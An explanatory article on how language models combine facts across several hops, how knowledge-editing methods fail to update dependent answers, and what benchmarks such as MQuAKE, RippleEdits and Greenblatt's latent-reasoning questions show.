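# Multi-hop reasoning in language models when an intermediate fact is changed

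## What a chain of facts is, and four ways to change one link

The answer to a multi-hop question depends on two or more linked facts. For example, answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" requires knowing who holds the office and who that person's spouse is. When a new Prime Minister takes over, the answer changes, although nobody has married or divorced. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often fail to update the answer. Researchers can alter a model so that it names the new Prime Minister correctly, but it may still name the previous one's spouse. The example comes from *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for models altered in this way.

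A model's knowledge dates from its training, and retraining from scratch after every change in the world would cost too much, so there is interest in methods that correct a single fact and update whatever follows from it. Changing a fact also helps test how a model reasons. A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show whether the model combined the separate facts or recalled a combination it had memorised during training. If one of the facts is then changed, the model will give the new answer if it combines the facts, but the old one if it relies on memory. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) points out that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the base facts will never be enough to update the complex ones.

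### Facts, hops and the bridge entity

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple (s, r, o): a subject, a relation and an object. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, work with a pair of triples about a song:

(Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
(John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

John Lennon is the object of one triple and the subject of the other, and this overlap makes the pair a chain. A chain of n facts is

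C = ⟨(s₁, r₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ)⟩, where oᵢ = sᵢ₊₁.

The question built from the chain mentions s₁ and the relations, and asks for oₙ. Each lookup is a hop, so "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is a two-hop query. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that ends one hop and begins the next.

Yang and colleagues treat a relation as a function, which shows how the second fact depends on the first. They write the first fact as performer(Imagine) = John Lennon and the whole query as spouse(performer(Imagine)). The notation assumes that each subject has one object, or at least one that is much better known than the others (Lennon, for example, married twice).

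An edit is a change meant to replace one object in one fact, written (s, r, o → o*). Suppose a researcher makes the edit (Imagine, performer, John Lennon → Kurt Cobain). By the rule that each object is the next subject, the second triple must now start from Cobain, and the chain becomes

(Imagine, performer, Kurt Cobain)
(Kurt Cobain, spouse, Courtney Love).

The answer is now Courtney Love, although no fact about a marriage was edited. It is still true that Lennon married Ono, but the chain now uses Cobain's marriage to Love instead, which the model presumably learned in training. In terms of functions, the edit changes the value of "performer" for one input and leaves "spouse" unchanged for every input. The composite gives a different answer because "spouse" now receives Cobain instead of Lennon.

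In a longer chain the replacement runs all the way down. One case from Zhong and colleagues asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Originally the chain goes from the film to Andrew Stanton, to Pixar, to Emeryville. With James Watt as the creator, it goes through the University of Glasgow to Glasgow, and every fact after the edited one has a new subject. (The test case also moves the university's headquarters to Beijing, so the expected answer there is Beijing.)

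A single edit affects the answers to many questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must implicitly add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the Colosseum's country must change too. Other facts must stay the same. After the Cobain edit, the birthplace of the performer of "Imagine" should change, but Lennon's birthplace and the song's release date should not.

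### First-hop and second-hop edits

An edit can change either fact in a two-hop chain. The table shows the Cobain edit alongside another fictitious edit, in which Lennon is married to Marie Curie.

| | First-hop edit | Second-hop edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | (Imagine, performer, John Lennon → Kurt Cobain) | (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono → Marie Curie) |
| Chain after the edit | Imagine → Kurt Cobain → Courtney Love | Imagine → John Lennon → Marie Curie |
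| Role of the new object | Bridge entity | Final answer |
| Correct new answer | Courtney Love | Marie Curie |
| Old answer | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono |
| Bridge given as the answer | Kurt Cobain | John Lennon |

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, using the question of which country contains the world's tallest building. A first-hop edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building instead of the Burj Khalifa, so the answer should change from the United Arab Emirates to France. A second-hop edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the answer should be Spain.

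The difference matters for scoring because, after a second-hop edit, the correct answer is the name that the edit has just written into the model. A model that repeats this name whenever the topic comes up will therefore appear to have reasoned. After a first-hop edit, repeating the new name gives a wrong answer. The correct answer depends on a fact that was not in the edit, so it is much better evidence that the model has combined facts. First-hop edits are not always harder in practice, however. In Shi (2026), *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ordinary further training does far better on questions whose answer is the new name, whereas He and colleagues, who wrote a fact into one early layer, got more questions right after first-hop edits.

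"First" and "second" describe a fact's place in a particular query. Lennon's marriage is the second hop in the query about "Imagine", but would be the first in a query about the birthplace of Lennon's spouse.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. The vector after a given layer is called the hidden state. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector initially encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer then adds information, and the vector after the last layer is used to score every possible next token. The layers run in a fixed order, once each per pass. Among the models Biran and colleagues studied, LLaMA 3 8B has 32 layers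 and LLaMA 3 70B has 80.

A layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The model must produce its answer from the hidden state at the final "is" of the query, and without attention that state would contain no information from "Imagine". *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) uses the term "bridge routing heads" for individual units of attention that carry an already-resolved bridge entity into the final answer.

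The other part is the feed-forward or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Much factual recall seems to happen here. Researchers often describe it as a key-value memory, in which a pattern standing for John Lennon goes in and attributes of Lennon come out. Biran and colleagues took two-hop queries that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly and checked which part of the network moved the eventual answer to the top of the list of candidates. They found that an MLP update did this in 68.5% of cases and an attention update in 28.8%. Attention's share is large enough that "facts live in the MLP layers" is a simplification, though a useful one.

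The fixed order of layers constrains how a model answers a two-hop query. The model has to identify Lennon in one layer and look up his spouse in a later one. If it identifies Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied the spouse, the model cannot return to those layers in the same pass.

Writing out the intermediate answer gets around this. Once the model has written "John Lennon", those tokens enter at the bottom layer like any other input, so every layer can use the bridge entity on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that written text is the only way information gets from later layers back to earlier ones, and compare it to working memory.

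Latent reasoning means combining facts inside the network without writing intermediate steps. Explicit reasoning, or chain of thought, means writing the steps as text before the answer. A model can do both at once. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) observes that a model that takes two latent hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deep in the same length of text as one that takes a single hop.

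Models asked a multi-hop question tend to write out their steps unprompted. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that 75% of answers were step-by-step before editing and 81.3% after. Tests of latent reasoning, which happens without written steps, therefore have to discourage this. He et al. put text before the question that encourages an immediate answer, and Shi's main tests cut the output off after ten tokens.

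### Four places to change a link

A researcher can make the edit about "Imagine" in any of four places.

The weights are numbers that are learned during training and stay fixed while the model runs. A researcher can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on sentences that state the new fact, or by a locate-then-edit method such as ROME, which calculates a change to one chosen MLP layer. The question then contains no hint of the edit. While answering a question about somebody's spouse, the model has to retrieve Kurt Cobain from its weights in a form that the second hop can use. This tests whether the new fact is integrated with the rest of the model's knowledge, and most of the failures that prompted research in this field are of this kind.

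A researcher can leave the weights alone and change a link in the prompt, the text given to the model, by writing "The performer of Imagine is Kurt Cobain" before the question. Because the prompt supplies the new fact, this tests only whether the statement overrides what the model learned in training and whether the model can combine it with a stored fact about Cobain's marriage. If the prompt also supplies the marriage, the model needs no stored facts and the task is closer to reading comprehension. On Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, stating the edit in the prompt scored better than the weight-editing methods they compared it with.

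A third way to change a link is to alter the model's hidden states in the middle of its computation. In patching, researchers replace one hidden state with another and observe how the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related but more selective intervention on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers suppressed the internal features representing Texas and activated those representing California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because the researchers supply the result of the first hop, such an experiment tests only whether later layers use the bridge entity. A success doesn't show whether an edit to the weights would have led the model to produce the right bridge entity itself.

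The last place to change a fact is in a step of the model's written reasoning. Suppose the model has written that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon and that his spouse is Yoko Ono. The researcher changes the name in the first statement to Kurt Cobain and has the model continue. If the answer changes to match the new name, the written step influenced it; if not, the model may have reached its answer without using that step.

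That inference may not hold, because the sentence about Yoko Ono is still in the text and the model could copy it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes negative results from changing single steps to this kind of redundancy, because the model can recover the right answer from the remaining steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model reading a finished chain mainly follows any explicit statement of the answer, whatever the intermediate steps contain. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, so the model has no later text to copy.

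Applying all four changes to the same question can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a model fails after an edit to its weights but outputs "Courtney Love" when the prompt names Cobain, or when a researcher patches Cobain into its hidden states. The model evidently holds the fact about Cobain's marriage and can use it, so the fault must lie in how the edit stored the new performer or in how the model retrieves him mid-question. A model that fails under all four changes may lack the fact about Cobain's marriage.

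### What comes out

After a first-hop edit, a model may give the correct new answer, the old answer, the bridge entity, or something unrelated. Shi prints outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that show each kind of error. After an edit making Portugal the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned model still gave the old answer, Rome, as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After an edit making the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the model gave the bridge entity, "Latvia", as her country's official language. After an edit making the Japanese statesman Iwakura Tomomi a citizen of New Zealand, a model trained with extra practice questions gave an unrelated answer, naming as head of government Andrew Scott Brown, who fits neither country.

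Bridge answers are common, making up between 25% and 56% of the errors that Shi counted after first-hop edits by fine-tuning, with or without practice questions. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured the same tendency as a probability. They used ROME to edit GPT-J, an older open model, with changes such as making Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and then asked questions such as which college Microsoft's founder attended. The average probability of the edited name ("Steve Jobs" in place of a college) rose from 0.27% to 41.03%. The correct answer reached 17.96%, and the old answer fell from 12.61% to 3.65%. In that experiment, the old fact had largely lost its influence, and the main obstacle to a correct answer was the model's tendency to give the new name instead.

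An old answer is harder to interpret. "Rome" could come from a memorised link between gelato and Rome that skips the country (a shortcut), or from a second hop that ran properly but started from Italy. The output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the hidden states.

Scoring rules can also make the groups harder to tell apart. Many tests count an output as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, even beside the bridge or the old answer. Shi rescored the first-hop questions, requiring the answer in the first clause and rejecting any output that also named the bridge or the old answer. This lowered the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy from 30% to 15%.

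## Benchmarks that edit a model and ask the questions that depend on the edit

Before 2023, researchers judged an edit mainly by whether the model gave the new fact when the question was reworded and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. A model edited to name a new Prime Minister could pass both checks and still name the previous one's spouse when asked who the Prime Minister is married to. Two 2023 benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, added questions whose answers should change because of the edit.

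### How MQuAKE works

Zhong and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They chose 37 common relations and the most common fifth of entities, and linked the facts into chains of two, three or four. They prompted GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, for each fact separately, and kept only the chains in which it got every fact right.

The larger part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, uses fictitious edits. For each chain, the researchers picked one or more facts, swapped the object for another of the same kind, and followed Wikidata from the new object to a new final answer. They kept a case only if GPT-J also answered correctly on the unedited facts in the new chain. The smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes in Wikidata between its April 2021 and April 2023 snapshots. Most later papers use a sample of 3,000 cases from MQuAKE-CF,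 which originally had 1,000 chains of each length.

GPT-3.5 turned each chain into a question, worded three ways. A model passes the case if it answers any of the three versions correctly.

The WALL-E case contains two edits:

(WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton → James Watt)
(University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Glasgow → Beijing)

The two edits are connected by a true, unedited fact, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. The benchmark has three measures. The first tests whether the model recalls the edits by naming Watt as the creator and Beijing as the location. The second also requires it to name Watt's employer, which covers every fact in the new chain. The third is the multi-hop question itself, which asks for the city of the employer's headquarters. "Emeryville" was the answer before the edits, and "Glasgow" would suggest that the model used the first edit and missed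 the second. "Beijing" is correct, but the second edit has also just written that name into the model.

### GPT-J before and after editing

Before any edit, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly, although it could recall all the facts behind them. Zhong and colleagues then edited it for one case at a time. After MEMIT, a locate-then-edit method that spreads its changes over several layers, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the edits, and in 91.3% of cases it recalled every fact in the new chain. But it answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly, and 7.4% after edits with ROME.

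Forgetting cannot explain a drop this large. After MEMIT, at least one necessary fact was missing in 8.7% of cases. Even if GPT-J had answered all of those cases correctly before the edit, losing them would have lowered the score only to 31.8%. In at least 84.3% of cases (91.3 minus 7.0), the edited model could state every fact in the chain when asked for each one separately, but failed all three phrasings of the question that combined them.

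However, GPT-J may have memorised some of the original answers, so the 40.5% baseline may overstate how well it reasoned before the edit. It can't have memorised a chain of facts linking WALL-E to Beijing. Part of the fall may therefore come from memorised answers that no longer apply, rather than from any loss of reasoning.

Having the model write out its steps (chain of thought) helped only a little, raising accuracy to 11.8% after MEMIT and 19.9% after ROME. This is surprising because a model that writes out its steps only has to answer a series of simple questions, and the MEMIT-edited model could answer all of them in 91.3% of cases when they were asked separately.

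### Longer chains and more edits

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested several methods on a corrected version of the 3,000 cases. Accuracy did not fall steadily as chains got longer, as it would if errors simply accumulated from hop to hop. The methods include AlphaEdit, a newer locate-then-edit method designed to protect existing knowledge, and CaKE, which fine-tunes the model on practice questions about each new fact. Their own method, MCircKE, fine-tunes only the parts of the network that seem to matter for a multi-hop question. All figures are percentages.

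| Model and method | Edit recalled | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 61.5 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 46.8 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 48.7 | 14.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, CaKE | 76.7 | 46.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 40.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MCircKE | 73.9 | 64.8 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 52.5 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
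| GPT-J, CaKE | 85.3 | 61.8 | 46.8 | 62.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-J, MCircKE | 85.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 59.3 |

Two-hop questions are easier than three-hop questions in every row, but in six of the eight rows the model does better with four hops than with three. Evidently, something besides chain length affects how hard a question is.

The number of edits is even harder to interpret as a measure of difficulty. With more edits, the model has to use more new facts, but the last fact in the chain is also more likely to be an edited one, which makes the answer a newly written name. If edits were placed at random in the chain, this would happen in a quarter of four-hop cases with one edit and three-quarters of those with three. A model that only repeats new names would then appear to get better at reasoning as the number of edits increased.

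The absolute scores in the table also differ from Zhong and colleagues' results. ROME on GPT-J scores 23.2% in the table but 7.4% in their corrected figures. Recall of the edits is also much lower for several methods, at about half for MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, so forgetting could explain more of the failure than it did in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. MCircKE also has an advantage because it chooses which parts of the network to train by running a multi-hop prompt built from the case's original facts, whereas someone correcting a fact in practice would not know which later questions will depend on it.

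### RippleEdits

MQuAKE covers one kind of consequence, a changed answer at the end of a chain. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, has six criteria, some for facts that should change and some for facts that should not. Their running example gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
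| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The two compositional criteria correspond to the two positions of an edit in a two-hop chain. Compositionality I tests an edit to the first hop, so the model must go through Carminowe to a fact about him that the edit didn't mention. Compositionality II tests an edit to the second hop, so the model must get from the record label to Prince, and the answer is then Carminowe. For an edit (s, r, o → o\*), the Compositionality I query is r′(r(s)), and the correct answer changes from r′(o) to r′(o\*). The Compositionality II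 query is r(r′(s′)), where s′ is another subject for which r′(s′) = s, and the correct answer changes from o to o\*.

The edits come from three groups of Wikidata facts. The first has 2,000 recent facts, which were added or changed after July 2022 and which older models would not have learned. The second has 1,000 facts about randomly chosen subjects, and the third has 1,000 about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. Edits in the random and popular groups replace the true object with a false one of the same type, for example London as the capital of France. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions, written from templates.

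Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, meaning that the model gave the new object when asked for it directly. They also dropped test questions that relied on facts the model had not known before the edit. As in MQuAKE, then, most of the failures are not due to missing facts.

Across the models and weight-editing methods, the average over all six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. That average flatters the methods. Models almost always handled aliases correctly, with scores of at least 86.8%, while the compositional and logical questions went much worse. The results for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, in percent, show how much the average can conceal:

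| Edited facts | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Logical generalization | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 30.3 | 46.2 | 21.8 | 58.0 |
| Random | 30.5 | 49.8 | 58.4 | 49.1 |
| Popular | 45.2 | 21.2 | 6.7 | 49.6 |

The two compositional scores are close when averaged over the three groups, at 35.3% and 39.1%. But for recent and random facts the model did clearly better when the answer was the newly written name, and for popular subjects it did clearly worse. There is no obvious reason for the reversal. Cohen and colleagues suggest that logical scores are poor on popular subjects because far more facts depend on those subjects. Popular subjects have an average of 115 Wikidata facts each, compared with 13 for random ones.

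The researchers also read 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave their original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these failures. They avoided answering in 31% to 45%, with phrases such as "unknown", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest. The failures come from the whole benchmark, not just the two-hop questions, but they suggest that an edit more often damages the answers to related questions than leaves them unchanged.

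### Scores in 2026

Newer methods and models do much better on MQuAKE. Shi tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on two-hop cases. Plain fine-tuning got 67% to 71% right, and CaKE got 73% to 75%. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, which trains the model to represent the bridge entity correctly, got 79% to 83%.

Locate-then-edit methods have not made similar progress. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a version of MQuAKE that presents the new knowledge as running text instead of triples. On Qwen2.5, MEMIT averaged 3.5% and AlphaEdit 7.8%, and on Qwen3 they averaged 4.5% and 5.1%.

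RippleEdits scores have also risen, but partly because the task has changed. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 839 edits of popular facts. It reports 52.6% on logical generalization for ROME on GPT-J, where Cohen and colleagues had found 5.5%. In the newer experiment, every method edited the main fact in a batch with a set of related facts, some of which also had to change. Software outside the model had already worked out those changes using logical rules. A high score shows that a method can write several consistent facts at once, which is useful, but the model has to infer much less.

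The best method in that comparison, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, plans related changes together and rejects edits that look risky. With LLaMA 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, which measures whether other facts about the subject stay the same. The established methods still preserve facts poorly. On GPT-J, five of them changed an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but they also corrupted an average of 64.7% of the facts that the model had right before the edit and should have kept.

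### Errors in MQuAKE

Many of MQuAKE's cases contradict each other when researchers apply them together to one model. One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another depends on his real citizenship. Two others change the maker of the Ford Mustang, one to Nintendo and the other to Fiat. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that if all 3,000 cases apply at once, edits from other cases make the official answers to 998 of them wrong. It deleted those cases, which left a set called MQuAKE-2002.

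A fuller audit followed from a separate team, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. They counted how many edited cases conflict with one another at different scales:

| Cases edited together | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited cases with a wrong official answer | 0 | 14 | 265 | 619 | 998 |

The zero in the first column matters most for the GPT-J results, because those came from editing one case at a time. Zhong and colleagues released a corrected version of MQuAKE in 2024, and the main results changed little, from 43.4% to 40.5% before editing and from 7.6% to 7.4% after ROME.

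Incomplete questions are a more awkward problem because they affect even a single edit. One case is supposed to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three phrasings ask about Mohler's own religion. If an edit gives him a new employer, the expected answer changes even though the question as written doesn't depend on his employer. Zhong, Lu and colleagues found that 672 of the 3,000 cases had information missing from every phrasing, and the 2024 correction did not fix them. But these cases can't account for the collapse. If the same share of cases had been impossible to answer in the GPT-J experiment, removing them would raise MEMIT's score only from 7.0% to about 9%.

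The errors do more harm to comparisons between stronger methods. GWalk leaves the model's weights unchanged and looks up edits in an external graph. With 1,000 cases edited together, it scored 36.1% on the original data, 41.0% on the 2024 correction and 57.4% on the repaired version by Zhong, Lu and colleagues. MeLLo, an earlier lookup method, scored between 14.1% and 14.6% on all three. Much of the repair involves hiding conflicting edits from the lookup store for each question. That doesn't work for a model whose weights already contain every edit, so the team also made a set of 6,334 cases for weight-editing methods.

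### What a correct answer is worth

Both benchmarks score answers leniently. RippleEdits accepts any output of up to 20 tokens that contains the right name or an alias, and MQuAKE gives a model three attempts, each with a different phrasing of the question. A model with a 20% chance on each phrasing would pass 49% of cases if the attempts were independent. They are not, so the real inflation is smaller. Because lenient scoring can only raise scores, the 7% scores are more convincing as evidence of failure and the 70% or 80% scores less convincing as evidence of success. Shi's stricter rescoring halved the accuracy of one fine-tuned model, which also suggests that lenient scoring inflates results.

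*PokeMQA* (2023) uses a stricter measure that gives credit only if every intermediate answer and the final answer are correct. This rules out lucky guesses, but it works only for systems that split the question into parts and write down each answer, so it cannot test latent reasoning.

The strangeness of the edits may not be the main obstacle, although a model arguably should resist an edit that credits James Watt, who died in 1819, with a Pixar film. If strangeness were the main obstacle, models should combine real new facts more easily than invented ones. On RippleEdits, however, GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT scored 30.3% on Compositionality I for recent, real facts and 30.5% for random, false ones. The comparison is imperfect because the recent facts were new to the model and often had no old answer to displace, but this should have made them even easier to combine.

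The most serious limitation is that most papers report a single average for first-hop and second-hop edits. He et al. separated the two in their test questions from MQuAKE, with 240 cases for the first hop and 359 for the second. Of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 have the newly written object as their answer, so a model that always replied with that object would score 80% without combining any facts. Plain fine-tuning scored 71% on the mixed questions but 30% on a separate set of 213 questions about first-hop edits.

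## Tests of whether unedited models combine facts without writing steps

An edit can't change the answer to a two-hop question if the model recalls that answer directly instead of working it out from the edited fact. Knowing how often unedited models combine stored facts therefore helps in judging whether the editing method is at fault when an edited model still gives the old answer.

### The compositionality gap

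In 2022, Press and co-authors tested GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that the models consistently failed at the combined question even when they could answer both hops separately. Press and co-authors called this shortfall the compositionality gap.

In the function notation, a two-hop question starts from x and asks for g(f(x)). An example counts towards the gap if the model can get from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but can't get from x to g(f(x)) directly. The gap is the proportion of such examples, and its size depends on the denominator. Suppose a model knows both hops of 50 questions out of 100, and answers 15 of those 50 when the hops are combined. The 35 failures are 35% of all the questions but 70% of those for which the model knows both hops.

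GPT-J's score of 40.5% on MQuAKE before editing is a measurement of this kind. The benchmark contains only chains whose facts GPT-J knew, so both ways of counting give the same gap, 59.5%. On most of the benchmark, GPT-J failed to combine the facts even before any were edited, so there was no working inference for an edit to change.

Newer models still have a gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* tested models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek and GPT families. Some of its tasks have little to do with facts about the world, such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Others are ordinary two-hop questions, such as what the capital is of the country where a park lies, or what year a book's author was born.

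### Shortcuts and SOCRATES

The compositionality gap measures failures, so it doesn't show how a model got the other questions right. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that combines the facts gets from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States. But a model could also reach the right answer without using the year. Plenty of text mentions Johansson and the United States together, so the model could have learned to go straight from one to the other. Or it could ignore Johansson and guess the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country.

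Yang and colleagues' test set, SOCRATES, excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training text. They also removed questions that a model might get right by guessing or from a name that gives away the answer, such as "University of Glasgow" in a question about the university's city.

This filter would remove the query about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", because almost any long article about the song mentions Yoko Ono.

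The filter can't be exact because companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers can only estimate which names appear together in it. The filter also errs on the strict side. Two names may appear in the same document without the model memorising any link between them, so some of the excluded questions may be ones that models answer by combining facts.

Yang and colleagues report "latent composability", which is how often a model that knows the separate facts can combine them without writing anything down. It is essentially the complement of the compositionality gap. The best models reached 80% on questions with a country as the bridge, but 5% on questions with a year as the bridge. Models did much better when they could write out their steps.

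The difference between 80% and 5% means that these models could combine facts well for some kinds of question and hardly at all for others. An average over both would mostly reflect how many of each kind the test contained.

It is less clear why years are so much harder. Yang and colleagues found that an internal representation of the intermediate answer formed more often in the types of question with higher composability. So in many of the failures, the year may never have become available to the second hop. That doesn't explain why a representation of a country forms more readily than one of a year.

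One possible explanation is that models get more practice at looking things up from a country than from a year. A lot of text starts from a country and gives its capital, language, currency or leader, while years more often come at the end of a fact, as the date when something happened. Years may also need to be represented more precisely. A vague representation of 1984 could as easily be 1983 or 1985, and only 1984 had a Summer Olympics, whereas France would still be recognisable from a vague representation. Both explanations are guesses, and the composability scores can't show which is right.

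The country result is relevant to the editing failures. Shi's three examples of wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B all came from questions with a country as the bridge, the kind that the best unedited models handle well. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and may be worse at these questions, but it would be hasty to attribute its errors to a general inability to combine facts.

### Greenblatt's questions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, avoided shortcuts by writing questions that join facts with no natural connection, rather than by searching training text for pairs of names. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Probably no document links the two.

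Each question starts from a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or the number of representatives a US state has in Congress. The number then leads to an element, to the state that joined the union in that position, or to the winner of an award in a certain year. Further hops go from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from an award winner to the year or day of the month of their birth. One four-hop question starts from the age at which Che Guevara died, then goes to the best actress winner at the Academy Awards ceremony with that number, and then to the day of the month on which she was born. The answer is the state that joined the union in that position. Guevara died at 39, Elizabeth Taylor won at the 39th Academy Awards, she was born on the 27th of February, and the 27th state was Florida.

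Greenblatt also avoided phrases so familiar that they act as names. For example, "the 17th US president" is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question that begins with it has one hop fewer than it seems to.

Greenblatt designed the test's question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He applied the same principle to the intermediate values, so that a model couldn't do well by guessing a likely one. The scoring is also much stricter than MQuAKE's or RippleEdits', because a response is marked wrong if it includes any explanation before the answer.

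The models could recall the individual facts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it was allowed to reason in writing. If errors only accumulated from one hop to the next, a model with that accuracy per hop would still answer almost 99% of four-hop questions correctly. Without written steps, accuracy was far lower. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and for Claude Opus 4, with and without "filler", a meaningless count from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

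| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops, with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. The three-hop score is no better than guessing, and Opus 4's 7% is only slightly better. On four hops, every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance. Progress has not been steady, since Opus 4 outscored the newer Opus 4.5.

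A two-hop question has one join between hops, and a three-hop question has two. If Gemini manages each join with the same probability, its 60% on two-hop questions means we would expect 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, on three-hop questions. It scored 34%. The same calculation gives about 22% for four hops, but Gemini scored near chance. Accumulating errors alone don't seem to explain that result. Gemini may not have enough layers for four hops, although the four-hop questions may also be harder in other ways.

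Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which three-hop questions Gemini got right. For example, Gemini correctly named the state flower of the state whose number is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died (37, which leads to Nebraska). It got the same question wrong when the number was the atomic number of nickel (28, which leads to Texas), although the Texas bluebonnet is not obscure.

The large difference between Opus 4 and Gemini in the main results partly reflects which facts the questions were about. On all the two-hop questions, Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 60%, but on a subset with more prominent facts, they scored 52% and 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, who don't appear in the subset.

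Nearly all of these chains run through a number, sometimes a year. To name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, a model has to work out the year 1943. The SOCRATES results suggest that such questions should be nearly impossible. Newer models may have become better at them, but many of Greenblatt's numbers are also commonly used to identify things. People often look up an element by its atomic number, but much less often look up an event by the year an actress was born.

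#### Why a meaningless count helps

Filler raised Gemini's three-hop score from 18% to 34% and Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. Accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more filler. Repeating the question several times raised accuracy by a similar amount.

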